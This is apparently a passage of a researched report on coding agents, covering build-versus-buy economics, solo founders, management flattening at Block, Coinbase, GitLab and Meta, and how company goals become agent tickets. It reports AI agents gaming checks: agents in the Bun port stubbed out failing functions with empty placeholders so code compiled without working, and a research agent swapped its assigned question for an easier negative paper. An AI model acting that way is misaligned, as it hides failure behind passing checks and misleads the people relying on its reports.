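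Klotz concludes that building software in-house has become most attractive for simple utilities and for software that sets a company apart from its competitors. He expects companies to keep buying regulated software and systems they cannot operate without. He also points out that a company that builds with agents still depends on outsiders. It owns the code but usually rents the AI from a provider, which sets the prices and may see the company's source code and business rules.

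Instead of writing its own software or buying a complete product, a customer can assemble a system from several suppliers' parts. This used to be so much trouble that most customers paid extra for the complete product. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that agents can now do much of this assembly, so customers will pay mainly for the parts that are still hard to connect. A software vendor could then lose sales even if none of its customers starts writing software.

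The S&P index of software and services companies fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, which Klotz attributes to investors' fears that customers would build their own software. The fall reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many companies cancelled subscriptions. Klotz's analysis is conceptual, and he considers the practice too new for large-scale measurement. The rise in new apps described earlier doesn't measure it either, because app stores don't list the tools that companies write for themselves.

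### Very small companies with high revenue

A company might need only one person if agents can do most of the work and it can buy the rest. Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?* describes a founder who sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, has over 10,000 paying customers and expects $10 million in revenue this year. He is the company's only employee, and AI writes the code and answers most customers.

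This founder is far from typical. According to Fortune (2026), the US Census Bureau counted 29.8 million businesses without employees, with combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion. That is an average of about $57,000 each, and he expects about 175 times as much. Most of these businesses have nothing to do with software, so the comparison is only a rough one.

Journalists write about the successes, so stories of successful solo founders can become more common even if each founder's chances stay the same. Suppose one solo founder in 1,000 reaches $1 million in revenue. If 100,000 people try, 100 will get there, and if cheap coding tools persuade another 100,000 to try, 200 will.

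Nasdaq's analysis of Census data, reported in Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), found that applications to start one-person businesses had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from businesses likely to hire had stayed largely flat. Nearly half the growth came from industries that use a lot of AI. An application is only a plan, and many of these businesses may never sell anything.

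Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* reports actual revenue for start-ups with a single founder that used the payments company's incorporation service, though some of these founders may have employees. In 2025 the median start-up's revenue over its first six months was 23% lower than a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth was 19% higher. The top tenth now earn 61 times as much as the median, up from 34 times four years ago. The median may have fallen because easier tools attracted founders with weaker ideas, or because the start-ups all compete for the same customers.

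The number of high-revenue businesses without employees jumped in 2022, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it counts them. *The Age of the Solopreneur* explains that the bureau used to assume that any business above a certain revenue had employees, and automatically reclassified it as an employer. The bureau raised these revenue limits that year, so comparing counts from before and after the change overstates the growth.

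Studies of start-ups with staff find more modest differences. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native ones were 25% smaller but had similar valuations, and their shares of managers and of entry-level staff were about 15% lower. All of them had been through the start-up programme Y Combinator or raised venture capital, so investors had already judged them promising. Valuations also partly reflect investors' expectations, which may be too optimistic about AI.

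A study described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* avoids part of this problem because it follows nearly 95,000 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, before anyone could have built a company around ChatGPT. Those whose work was most exposed to generative AI cut employment by about 8% after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The number of active start-ups in more exposed industries rose by about 7%, and the researchers found no overall loss of jobs. Many technology companies were cutting staff then for other reasons, which may account for some of the 8%. The cuts also came before coding agents were common, so the effect could be larger now.

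Fewer employees do not necessarily mean lower costs. In *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, Walker (2026) reports that AI-native start-ups spend as much as ever, or more, because payments for AI use replace wages. Revenue per employee therefore makes such a company look more efficient than it is. If a one-person company takes $10 million from customers and pays $6 million to suppliers of AI, computing and advertising, it has added $4 million of value. The suppliers' employees and machines produced the rest, and some of those suppliers are among the largest companies in the world.

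## What companies have changed in their structure

Most companies that adopt coding agents already have a hierarchy, and in 2026 several said they would remove layers of management, send managers back to coding, or use AI to pass on the information that managers used to relay. The best-known cases include Block, Coinbase, GitLab, Meta and the team at Anthropic that develops Claude Code. Much of the detail comes from the companies themselves, and Block, GitLab and Anthropic sell tools to companies that want to work in the same way.

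### Block's plan to do without the chain of command

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it was cutting more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders in a letter that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). He also promised a flatter structure and clearer accountability, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

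Dorsey then set out the new structure in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia and a member of Block's board. They argue that hierarchies exist mainly to move information. One person can manage only three to eight others, so a large organisation needs layers, and each layer slows information down.

Block's employees work remotely, so nearly everything they do leaves a record, such as a message, a document, a pull request or a recorded meeting. Block plans to have AI read these records and keep an up-to-date picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the company is putting its resources. Dorsey and Botha call this the company's "world model". An engineer could ask the system whether another team has finished its part, where she might once have waited for two managers to talk.

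A second model would describe Block's customers based on their payments. AI would use it to combine services such as lending and payroll into an offer for each customer. If a restaurant tends to run short of cash in a quiet season, the system could offer it a short loan before the owner asks. When the system can't meet a customer's need because Block lacks a service, that service would go on the list of things to build.

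People would have one of three roles:

- An individual contributor builds or operates something, for example as an engineer, a designer or a salesperson.
- A directly responsible individual, or DRI, owns a problem that cuts across teams. A DRI might spend 90 days on why a certain group of merchants is leaving, with full authority to draw on several teams.
- A player-coach helps other people improve at their work while still writing code or designing products.

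In Sequoia's podcast interview *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey says that employees still report to player-coaches. He wants player-coaches to be assigned people to coach, with no reporting line. He and Botha both reject the idea that AI will make most decisions. They expect AI to give people better information, while people judge whether a product fits the company's values and strategy.

Dorsey estimated in the interview that there were at most five people between him and any employee. He wanted to reduce this to two or three within the year, and ideally all 6,000 employees would report to him. Ten minutes with each of them would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year, so reporting to him would have to involve very little contact. By November, reducing the number to two or three was still a goal, according to Xataka's *Jack Dorsey acaba de explicar por qué despidió a 4.000 personas* (2026).

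Block has built some of the tools for this plan. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) describes Buzz, a shared workspace released in July that agents join as members and that logs every action under the agent's own identity. In November Block introduced Builderlab, a platform for business customers built on Buzz. Some developers who ran Buzz themselves found it "full of bugs", according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026). Nobody outside Block has measured whether its world model works well enough to replace the information managers used to pass on.

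The staff cuts went further than the changes in structure. At Block, Dorsey said in February that he preferred one deep cut to a series of smaller ones. By March the company had rehired at least four people, one of them after a "clerical error", according to Drecksler (2026) in *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs*. Block completed its restructuring in the second quarter. In November, Observer mentioned a reported second round of layoffs.

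### Fewer layers at Coinbase and GitLab

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 700 jobs, or 14% of its staff, in spring 2026. It also limited its hierarchy to five layers below its chief executive and chief operating officer, and required every leader to do individual work as well as manage, according to American Banker's *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff, citing crypto slump and AI* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's rule as "No pure managers". Leaders will reportedly have 15 or more direct reports, though this figure is unconfirmed.

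Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said the company was cutting 14% of its staff because he wanted it to be "lean, fast, and AI-native" and because it had to adjust its costs in a down market. *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026), from the crypto news site The Block, reports both reasons. The site is unrelated to Dorsey's company, Block.

GitLab sells a platform on which companies store, test and release their code. In May 2026 its chief executive, Bill Staples, announced in letters to customers, investors and staff that it planned to remove up to three management layers in some functions, because eight layers was "too deep" for a company of its size (GitLab, 2026). It also planned to reorganise research and development into about 60 small teams, nearly twice as many as before, and to use agents to automate reviews, approvals and handoffs. Staples told staff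 that the aim was not to cut costs and that GitLab would reinvest the vast majority of the savings.

GitLab published the plan before deciding which jobs to cut, and asked managers to help work out the details. Employees could apply to leave voluntarily within a week. The Next Web's *GitLab cuts 7% of workforce and flattens management* (2026) put the cut at about 7% of roughly 2,580 employees. GitLab's letters don't include this figure, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

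These limits on layers are less strict than they sound. If every leader has the same span S, then L levels below the top can hold S + S² + … + S^L people. The table shows the smallest span that would fit everyone, based on this formula. Employees without subordinates count as the lowest level, and GitLab's eight layers are assumed to include them.

| Company | Staff | Levels below the top | Smallest span |
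|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab before the change | 2,580 | 8 | 2.5 |
| GitLab with three fewer layers | 2,580 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Coinbase under its new limit | 4,200 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Block in the podcast interview | 6,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Block with three people between Dorsey and anyone | 6,000 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Block with two people between them | 6,000 | 3 | 18 |

Actual spans must be wider on average than these, because some chains of command are shorter than the longest one. Even so, GitLab and Coinbase could meet their targets with spans within the three to eight that Dorsey and Botha consider manageable without AI. Only Block's goal requires wider spans. Coinbase's reported move to spans of 15 or more would be a far bigger change than its limit on layers, since a span of 16 would fit the whole company into three levels.

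GitLab's small teams could also create new coordination work. Thirty teams form 435 pairs that might need to agree on something, and 60 teams form 1,770. If each team can finish its work alone, few of those pairs matter. Otherwise, there will be more questions to settle between teams and fewer managers above them to settle those questions.

### Meta removes managers, then asks for some back

Meta began removing managers before coding agents were in wide use. In 2023, which Mark Zuckerberg called the "year of efficiency", the company asked many managers and directors to move into non-management jobs or leave. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, around 10% of its workforce, disproportionately affecting managers. It also reports that during the year Meta moved about 7,000 employees, including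 some former managers, into Applied AI, a new engineering division that trains models and helps bring them into Meta's products.

By September, Meta was asking some individual contributors in Applied AI whether they wanted to manage people again. Tronco attributes this to Business Insider, which relied on four people who knew about the plan. Employees are apparently free to decline, and it is unclear how many Meta has asked.

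Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta's AI team had 50 employees for every manager. This figure is also unconfirmed, and it may not refer to the same division. If one manager did have 50 direct reports, she could spend an average of at most 48 minutes on each in a 40-hour week, even if she did nothing else.

Meta had just moved thousands of people into a new division, where they probably had more questions than an established team would. It might have needed extra managers there for a while even if it had been right to remove them elsewhere. It is also possible that Meta removed too many managers and found out within months, which would fit the warning from Xu and colleagues against cutting managers in expectation of later savings.

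### Planning and review on the Claude Code team

Anthropic's Claude Code team changed its routines without announcing a cut in staff. In *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Anthropic, 2026), Fiona Fung, the team's director of engineering, says that checking code, reviewing it and keeping it secure now slow the team down, while writing it rarely does.

When Fung joined, the team wrote a six-month roadmap that was out of date by the third month. The team now plans "just in time". Someone builds a prototype, many colleagues try it, and the team acts on what they report. Discussions that used to centre on design documents now centre on prototypes and pull requests. This makes sense if building a prototype takes less effort than a long argument about whether to build it, but it suits a feature that people can try out and discard better than a promise to a customer.

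Claude handles style, tests and many bugs in code review. People review changes where their expertise matters, such as a lawyer judging how much risk to accept or a specialist checking security-sensitive code. Engineers who want to know why the code works as it does ask Claude before asking the person who submitted it.

Every new manager on the team starts as an engineer and ships code before managing anyone. Managers support small groups called pods, and people can move between pods as the work changes. The pods choose many of their own routines, but everyone has to use Claude Code. Any employee may question a process that no longer seems useful.

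Fung says that new engineers now ship real code in their first week and that in four months she hasn't seen a commit made without Claude's help. She recommends tracking how quickly new staff become effective, how long pull requests take and how many commits Claude assists. None of these measures quality. Pull requests can also get faster because people review fewer of them, as happened at the company with the doubling target, and the number of commits Claude assists mainly reflects how much a team uses Anthropic's product. Fung herself warns against confusing throughput with success.

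### Which parts of a manager's job are left

A manager relays information, sets priorities, settles conflicts, develops people and answers for results. The table shows who would do each of these under four of the designs. Reports about Meta describe which jobs it cut but say little about who took over the managers' tasks.

| Task | Block's plan | Coinbase | GitLab's plan | Claude Code team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
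| Relay information | AI model of the company | Managers, through fewer layers | Managers, through fewer layers, with agents handling some handoffs | Claude, for many questions |
| Set priorities | DRIs, using data on customers | Managers | Small teams, within the company's strategy | The team, using prototypes and feedback |
| Settle conflicts | DRIs, with no stated rule for disputes between them | Managers | Not specified | Not specified |
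| Develop people | Player-coaches | Managers who also do individual work | Managers | Managers who started as engineers |
| Answer for results | DRIs | Managers | Small teams | Not specified |

AI has the best chance of taking over the first task. If a manager spends her morning collecting progress reports and her afternoon repeating them to her own boss, a system that reads the same records can save much of that time. But it can only pass on what people have recorded. An experienced manager may know that a project is late because two engineers have stopped speaking to each other, which neither will have written down. Dorsey and Botha accept that people sense things the model can't, including trust and the mood in a room, and expect the people closest to the work to act on this without managers in between.

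Better information does less to settle conflicts. Suppose the online shop has one DRI for winning large customers and another for keeping the site fast. The first wants a higher order cap, the second a lower one, and both want the same engineer this week. AI can show them what the engineer is working on and estimate the effect of each cap, but it can't decide which of them should give way unless the company has already ranked their goals. In an ordinary hierarchy, their nearest shared boss would decide. As layers disappear, that boss is likely to be closer to the top, and in Dorsey's ideal company it would always be Dorsey.

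Dorsey and Botha think earlier flat companies failed because they had no way to move information without a hierarchy. They point out that Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, that many people left Zappos after it abolished management titles, and that Valve's structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Brian Halligan, who conducted the podcast interview, says he abolished organisation charts and titles at his own company, HubSpot, and brought them back after about nine months. He thinks an intelligent system might have helped. But he also says employees didn't like losing their titles, and AI that answers questions about projects won't change that.

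Two of these companies want managers to spend more of their time on work other than developing people. In a 40-hour week, a full-time manager with eight subordinates has five hours for each. A player-coach who codes for half the week and has 15 subordinates has 80 minutes for each. This can work if AI answers most of the subordinates' questions, but an engineer who needs help with a difficult colleague or a career decision may still want the five hours. GitLab's remaining managers will have the extra task of deciding individual bonuses under a new scheme with a target of 10% of salary.

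Accountability is clearer when one person owns a problem from start to finish. But a directly responsible individual at Block may move on after 90 days, while a software fault may take a year to appear. Block would then need someone else to answer for it, perhaps the people who run the service.

### What the remaining employees do

These changes make many jobs less specialised. On the Claude Code team, product managers now write a lot of code, and engineers also do design work and write content. Fung looks for people with a strong sense of what to build and for engineers with deep knowledge of large systems. She gives less weight to how much code a candidate can produce, because the models write the code. Dorsey expects that one person with agents might do work that used to need a team of ten, but he gives no measurements.

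Michelle Zatlyn, a co-founder of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says the company has found good builders where it didn't expect them, now that thousands of employees have access to AI tools (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). In the same article, Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, says she expects agents to appear on organisation charts, with employees responsible for training and deploying them. She adds that the agents will need context and a clear understanding of their goals, which may change.

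An organisation chart that included AI agents would show the engineers who direct them as a layer of management, so the company would look less flat than on a chart of people alone. These engineers now do part of a manager's job, such as setting tasks and checking results, but they may not have a manager's training or pay.

### Other reasons to remove managers

Companies had good reasons to cut managers in 2026 even if AI had changed nothing about how they worked.

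Dorsey admitted that Block over-hired during the pandemic, which he blamed on a company structure split between Square and Cash App, according to eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs*. Some of the reorganisation also came before the AI explanation. Hays (2024) reported that in July 2024 Dorsey was already regrouping employees by role, such as engineering and design, across the company's business lines. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) adds that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. But Dorsey told investors that 2025 had been a strong year, so financial trouble is a poor explanation for the cut.

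Financial trouble is a good explanation for the job cuts at Coinbase. The company lost $667 million in the last quarter of 2025, and its net income for the year fell by 51%. Dan Dolev, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, called the slump in crypto "probably the real reason for most of the cuts" and AI an "easy excuse", according to American Banker. Coinbase had also cut about 18% of its staff in June 2022, when its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, conceded that it had grown too quickly, and Fortune (2023) reported another round the following January. The crypto slump can account for the 700 lost jobs, but it less clearly explains why the remaining managers must also do individual work. AI may have influenced that decision, though a company short of money also has reason to want more output from its managers.

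Tronco reports that Meta expected a flatter structure to help offset the rising cost of its AI investments. A company can therefore cut managers because of AI even if AI does none of their work. The same can happen on a smaller scale at companies that only buy AI tools. At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month, a rate that would cost a company with 1,000 developers over $10 million a year. Shelagh Glaser, chief financial officer of the chip-design software company Synopsys, said that the cost of AI was "pretty reasonable until it wasn't", Rogelberg reports.

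Fashion probably played a part too. Coinbase made its announcement after Snap, Meta, Block, Amazon and Oracle had announced layoffs or restructuring that they linked to AI, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Armstrong wrote of rebuilding Coinbase "as an intelligence, with humans around the edge aligning it", which is very close to Dorsey and Botha's description of Block. Both companies also call their managers player-coaches. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading after its February announcement, which gave other chief executives a reason to copy it. The similar wording shows that ideas spread between these companies, but they may have copied ideas because they looked useful, not because they were fashionable.

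GitLab's restructuring is harder to attribute to AI. Staples says that AI is part of the plan, but also that the company grew into a shape that no longer suits it. Eight layers is deep for about 2,580 people by any of the calculations above, and a new chief executive could have removed three of them for the same reason in 2015, before companies had coding agents. The plan to automate approvals and handoffs depends more directly on agents.

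The effect of agents on how people work is clearest at the Claude Code team, where there were no layoffs that could also explain the changes. Even there, a six-month plan would probably have gone out of date without agents, because the product is young and its market moves fast.

### Results so far

Block, which had lost over 40% of its staff shortly before the third quarter of 2026, has published the most financial data. In that quarter, its gross profit rose 22% on a year earlier to $3.2 billion, while its spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million, according to Observer. CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) reports that adjusted operating income rose from $480 million to $923 million.

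Growth in the business, however, can explain most of the improvement. Gross profit rose by roughly $580 million. Losses on loans and other payments owed to Block, which come out after gross profit, rose by about $240 million, leaving a gain of $340 million. Operating income rose by $443 million, so lower spending elsewhere accounts for only about $100 million of that. The layoffs probably saved more than this, because a company growing by 22% would normally spend more on staff. But Cash App was expanding its lending and American consumers were spending freely, so the figures can't show how well the new structure works.

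Dorsey's target is a gross profit of more than $2 million per employee. Block expects a gross profit of $12.63 billion in 2026, or about $2.1 million for each of 6,000 employees. The year before, it made about $1 million for each of 10,000. Without any growth in gross profit, the staff cut alone would have raised the figure to $1.7 million. A company can reach such a target as soon as it lays people off, before anyone knows whether the remaining staff can keep its products working.

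There is even less evidence from the other companies. Coinbase and GitLab announced new structures but gave no evidence that these improve software or speed up decisions, and the main evidence from Meta is the reported request for more managers. None of the five has published a comparison of similar teams with and without the new structure. GitLab could have made one by reorganising half its teams six months before the rest, then comparing the two groups' releases, defects and staff departures.

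## How a company goal becomes an agent's instructions

By the time a coding agent starts work, people have turned the company's goal into a strategy, a target, a project and finally a ticket. Each version is more exact than the one before but leaves something out.

### From "keep more customers" to a web page

Suppose the online shop also sells a monthly delivery plan, and its executives want to keep more subscribers. Within a few weeks, this goal has become a task for an agent.

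| Step | In the example | What it adds | What it loses | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Be a shop that businesses are glad to buy from | A reason for the work | Nothing yet | Owners and directors |
| Strategy | Keep more customers | A choice about where to put effort | Other ways of serving the purpose | Executives |
| Target | Cut cancellations by 10% in 90 days | A number and a deadline | Why customers leave, and what they do after day 90 | Staff who talk to customers |
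| Project | Redesign the cancellation page | Work that a team can start | Causes that a page can't fix, such as late deliveries | Support and delivery staff |
| Specification | Ask for a reason, offer a discount, then let the customer confirm | Behaviour to build | The assumption that leaving stays easy | Product manager and designer |
| Standing instructions | Use the shop's standard buttons, and run the tests before finishing | Rules for every task in the repository | The reasons for the rules | Engineers who maintain the file |
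| Tests | Four checks, described below | A clear pass or fail | Anything the checks don't measure | A reviewer who tries to cancel |
| Single task | "Build the page in this ticket and make the tests pass" | Permission to begin | Everything above the ticket, unless someone passes it on | The agent, if it knows the goal |

Suppose 1,000 subscribers cancel in a normal 90 days, so the target is 900. Of the 1,000, 400 leave because deliveries are late, 250 because of the price, and 350 because they have closed or no longer need the plan. A new page can't make deliveries arrive on time. It can offer a discount, but to reach the target that way, the shop would need 40% of the customers who leave over the price to accept it. The shop would also reach the target if the page made cancelling so tedious that one customer in ten gave up trying.

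The tests wouldn't stop such a page, because they check only that it loads, shows the offer, records a reason, and ends the subscription once the customer has completed every step. A page with seven screens, each with a large button for keeping the plan and a tiny grey link for leaving, passes all four. The agent may have copied a common design from the many real websites that make it hard to leave, without trying to obstruct anybody.

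The shop could add a test that a customer can cancel in three clicks. That would rule out the seven screens but not the tiny link. Watching ten people try to cancel would reveal much more, but it takes staff time and somebody has to think of it. An engineer who built the page herself would have clicked through it dozens of times and might have complained to the product manager. If an agent builds it, the support staff may be the first to notice the problem, when angry customers call.

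Herbert Simon described organisations as chains of this kind in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Each step is a means to the step above it and an end for the step below. The executives see the page as a way to keep customers, while whoever builds it treats the finished page as the goal. This lets people work without constantly reconsidering the company's purpose. But Simon warned that people often state an end incompletely because they overlook other things they want, and that the choice of means is rarely neutral. Two pages can prevent the same number of cancellations but leave customers with very different opinions of the shop.

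### Why no instruction is complete

A more careful product manager would have written that cancelling must stay easy, but she might still have forgotten that the page has to work for blind customers, or that the shop mustn't charge people for the month after they leave. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't state what each party should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, extra terms take time to write, and nobody can check whether some of the most important terms have been met.

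*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to AI. It compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, because both capture only part of what people value. Contracts between people still work because laws and shared norms fill many of the gaps. The paper proposes research on AI that can draw on these laws and norms as people do. A ticket has the same kind of gaps as a reward function, though the two are different things.

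An engineer at the shop would fill gaps in the instructions using norms, context and fear of the consequences. A coding agent knows many general norms because its model has learned from a huge amount of human writing. If asked whether the seven-screen page was fair, it would probably say no. But it doesn't know the shop's own norms unless they are written down. If the founder once promised customers that they could leave at any time, a long-serving engineer will remember, but the agent needs to find the promise in a file.

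An agent has much less context than an engineer. The engineer may have heard at lunch that support is struggling with complaints about late deliveries, but the agent has only the ticket, the repository and whatever else its tools can reach. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), agents often fill gaps with their own assumptions and have difficulty recognising missing information, even when asking would improve the result.

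An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Its developer can train it to avoid some kinds of harm, but nobody can later hold the obstructive page against it. The people who assigned the task do have something to lose, so the company can rely on their caution if they check the work closely enough. But fear doesn't always help, because an engineer who worries about missing the target may knowingly build the page and keep quiet about it.

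### What to hand over along with the task

A company can make up for some of these gaps through the way it delegates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that the person or agent handing over a job must settle who has authority over what, who is responsible, and how to check the result, as well as splitting the job into pieces.

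An agent's authority can range from following an exact specification to breaking up the objective and choosing its own smaller goals. At the shop, the instructions should specify whether the agent may change the number of screens or drop the discount. They should also set limits, especially on actions that nobody can undo. For example, sending an email to all subscribers can do harm, even though drafting it is harmless.

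To make work checkable, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the delegator hands over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps dividing it until that is possible. This works well for a rule such as "never charge a customer who has cancelled", but badly for the fairness of the whole page, which can be lost when the delegator divides the job into parts that are each easy to test. The researchers accept that subjective tasks usually need people to say what they value, so the shop would have to leave the judgement about fairness to a person.

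An agent also needs the right to refuse an instruction or ask about it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically. They warn that if this zone is wide, a small misunderstanding can pass unquestioned from one agent to the next. Agents may be reluctant to challenge a request because their training favours agreement and obedience. Agents should therefore stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous.

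But these questions take up people's time, just as escalated problems take up a manager's. Agents therefore have to identify the few tasks that need a question, and the proposal doesn't show that current agents can.

### A port with old behaviour to match

The task is much easier to delegate if a working program already shows what the new one should do. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments. It had crashes and memory leaks, many of which the Rust language helps to prevent. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Claude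 model.

The old program served as most of the specification. Its tests were written in a third language, so they could run on either version, and they made more than a million individual checks. Sumner also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults, and they saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning.

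Even so, the instructions had gaps. When Sumner asked for the code to compile, or translate into a runnable program, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The code then compiled, but the program didn't work. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Agents also disrupted one another's work by running commands that affected shared files, until he forbade those commands. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and correcting the process, and left the code to the agents.

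The port passed every test on all six versions of the supported operating systems, and Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any. It still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary number in place, which reduced how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. The old code contained the right number, but the tests didn't check it.

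Nearly all of this comes from Sumner. Willison checked one part by examining his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number newer than any official release. This supports the claim that Anthropic was already using the Rust version, but it doesn't show how reliable that version is.

### Research with nothing to match

An open-ended research question gives an agent no existing program to copy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it has learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use and separate funds for computing.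 The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors found the first hypotheses reasonable and some minor findings interesting. But they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, because the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the evidence didn't support the conclusions.

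The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, which was easier to write up than an answer to the question it had been given. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their instructions required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, so a right to refuse might have helped.

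These agents also had their work checked by AI reviewers, which were instructed to judge like conference referees. The reviewers rejected the drafts round after round and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When a test failed in the port of Bun, an agent could look up the relevant behaviour in the old code, but an agent told by a reviewer that its experiment is weak still has to work out what a better one would be.

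The agents also ignored some plain instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them before anyone read them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to agents losing track of instructions during long tasks. When the researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, most of the same failures appeared.

The study covered only two research questions. The authors who graded the papers knew that AI had written them, and they had already chosen their own answers to the questions. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

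Existing behaviour may not explain all of the difference between the two cases. Sumner also had a stronger model and far more money, and he corrected the agents for 11 days, while the research agents got almost no guidance on the research itself. They might have produced a better paper if an expert had sent them back to exploring after the first day. However, Kirgis and colleagues report that a similar setup with an older model had previously built and released an iPhone app on its own. This fits the view that agents can do most of the engineering but have more trouble deciding what counts as a good answer.

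For the shop's cancellation page, ending a subscription correctly is like the port, because the old page shows what should happen. Working out how to keep more customers is closer to the research questions, and an agent that only gets the ticket will never consider it.

### Specifications written for agents

More teams now write down what they want before an agent starts coding. In spec-driven development, a team first writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the agent works from these. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all from 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for spec-driven development.

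The practitioners said that agents became more reliable but that planning and review took longer. They used specifications selectively, mainly for new features. Many also included technical details in them, which may help the agent but can go out of date as the code changes. Teams mostly compared the specification with the code when they finished a change, and paid less attention to whether the two still matched later. The reported benefits are practitioners' impressions, so they don't show how many faults a specification prevents.

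An instruction's wording can also affect whether an agent follows it. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* quotes a practitioner whose team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. The framework lists 40 practices for making expectations and decisions explicit, and a majority of the 15 practitioners who assessed it endorsed every one. Their endorsement doesn't show that agents produce better software when teams follow these practices.

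Agents often write the specification as well as the code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which 27 prompts asked an agent to write a specification, and a typical prompt was only 120 words long. Students or agents edited 12% of the specifications after coding started. Students may have little reason to maintain documents for a project that ends with the course. Companies can also easily leave the writing of specifications to agents, since GitHub's own tool for specification-based development has the agent draft the specification and the developer review it.

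The developer's review then becomes the main chance to compare the work with the goal. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers should concentrate on the specification and stop auditing every line of code, because an error in the specification carries over into every version that agents generate from it. The OpenAI team that built a product without writing code by hand similarly treats its documentation folder as the reference. This saves a lot of reading. At the shop, though, a reviewer could approve the specification for the cancellation page without noticing that it omits the rule that leaving must stay easy. To notice, she would have to know why the shop wanted the page.

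### Standing instructions in the repository

Rules that apply to every task usually go in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of the sets of instructions it examined. The rules most often cover code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow, and about half of the projects tell agents to verify their work before declaring it done. Research cited in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that only 14.5% of such files include anything about security.

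Instruction files such as AGENTS.md seem to do little to help agents solve tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and files written by agents lowered it by 2%, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. The agent-written files also made tasks about a fifth more expensive, because agents ran more tests and read more code. An earlier study cited by Voria and colleagues linked AGENTS.md files with a 28.6% shorter running time, so the effect on cost probably depends on what the file says and how the agent uses it.

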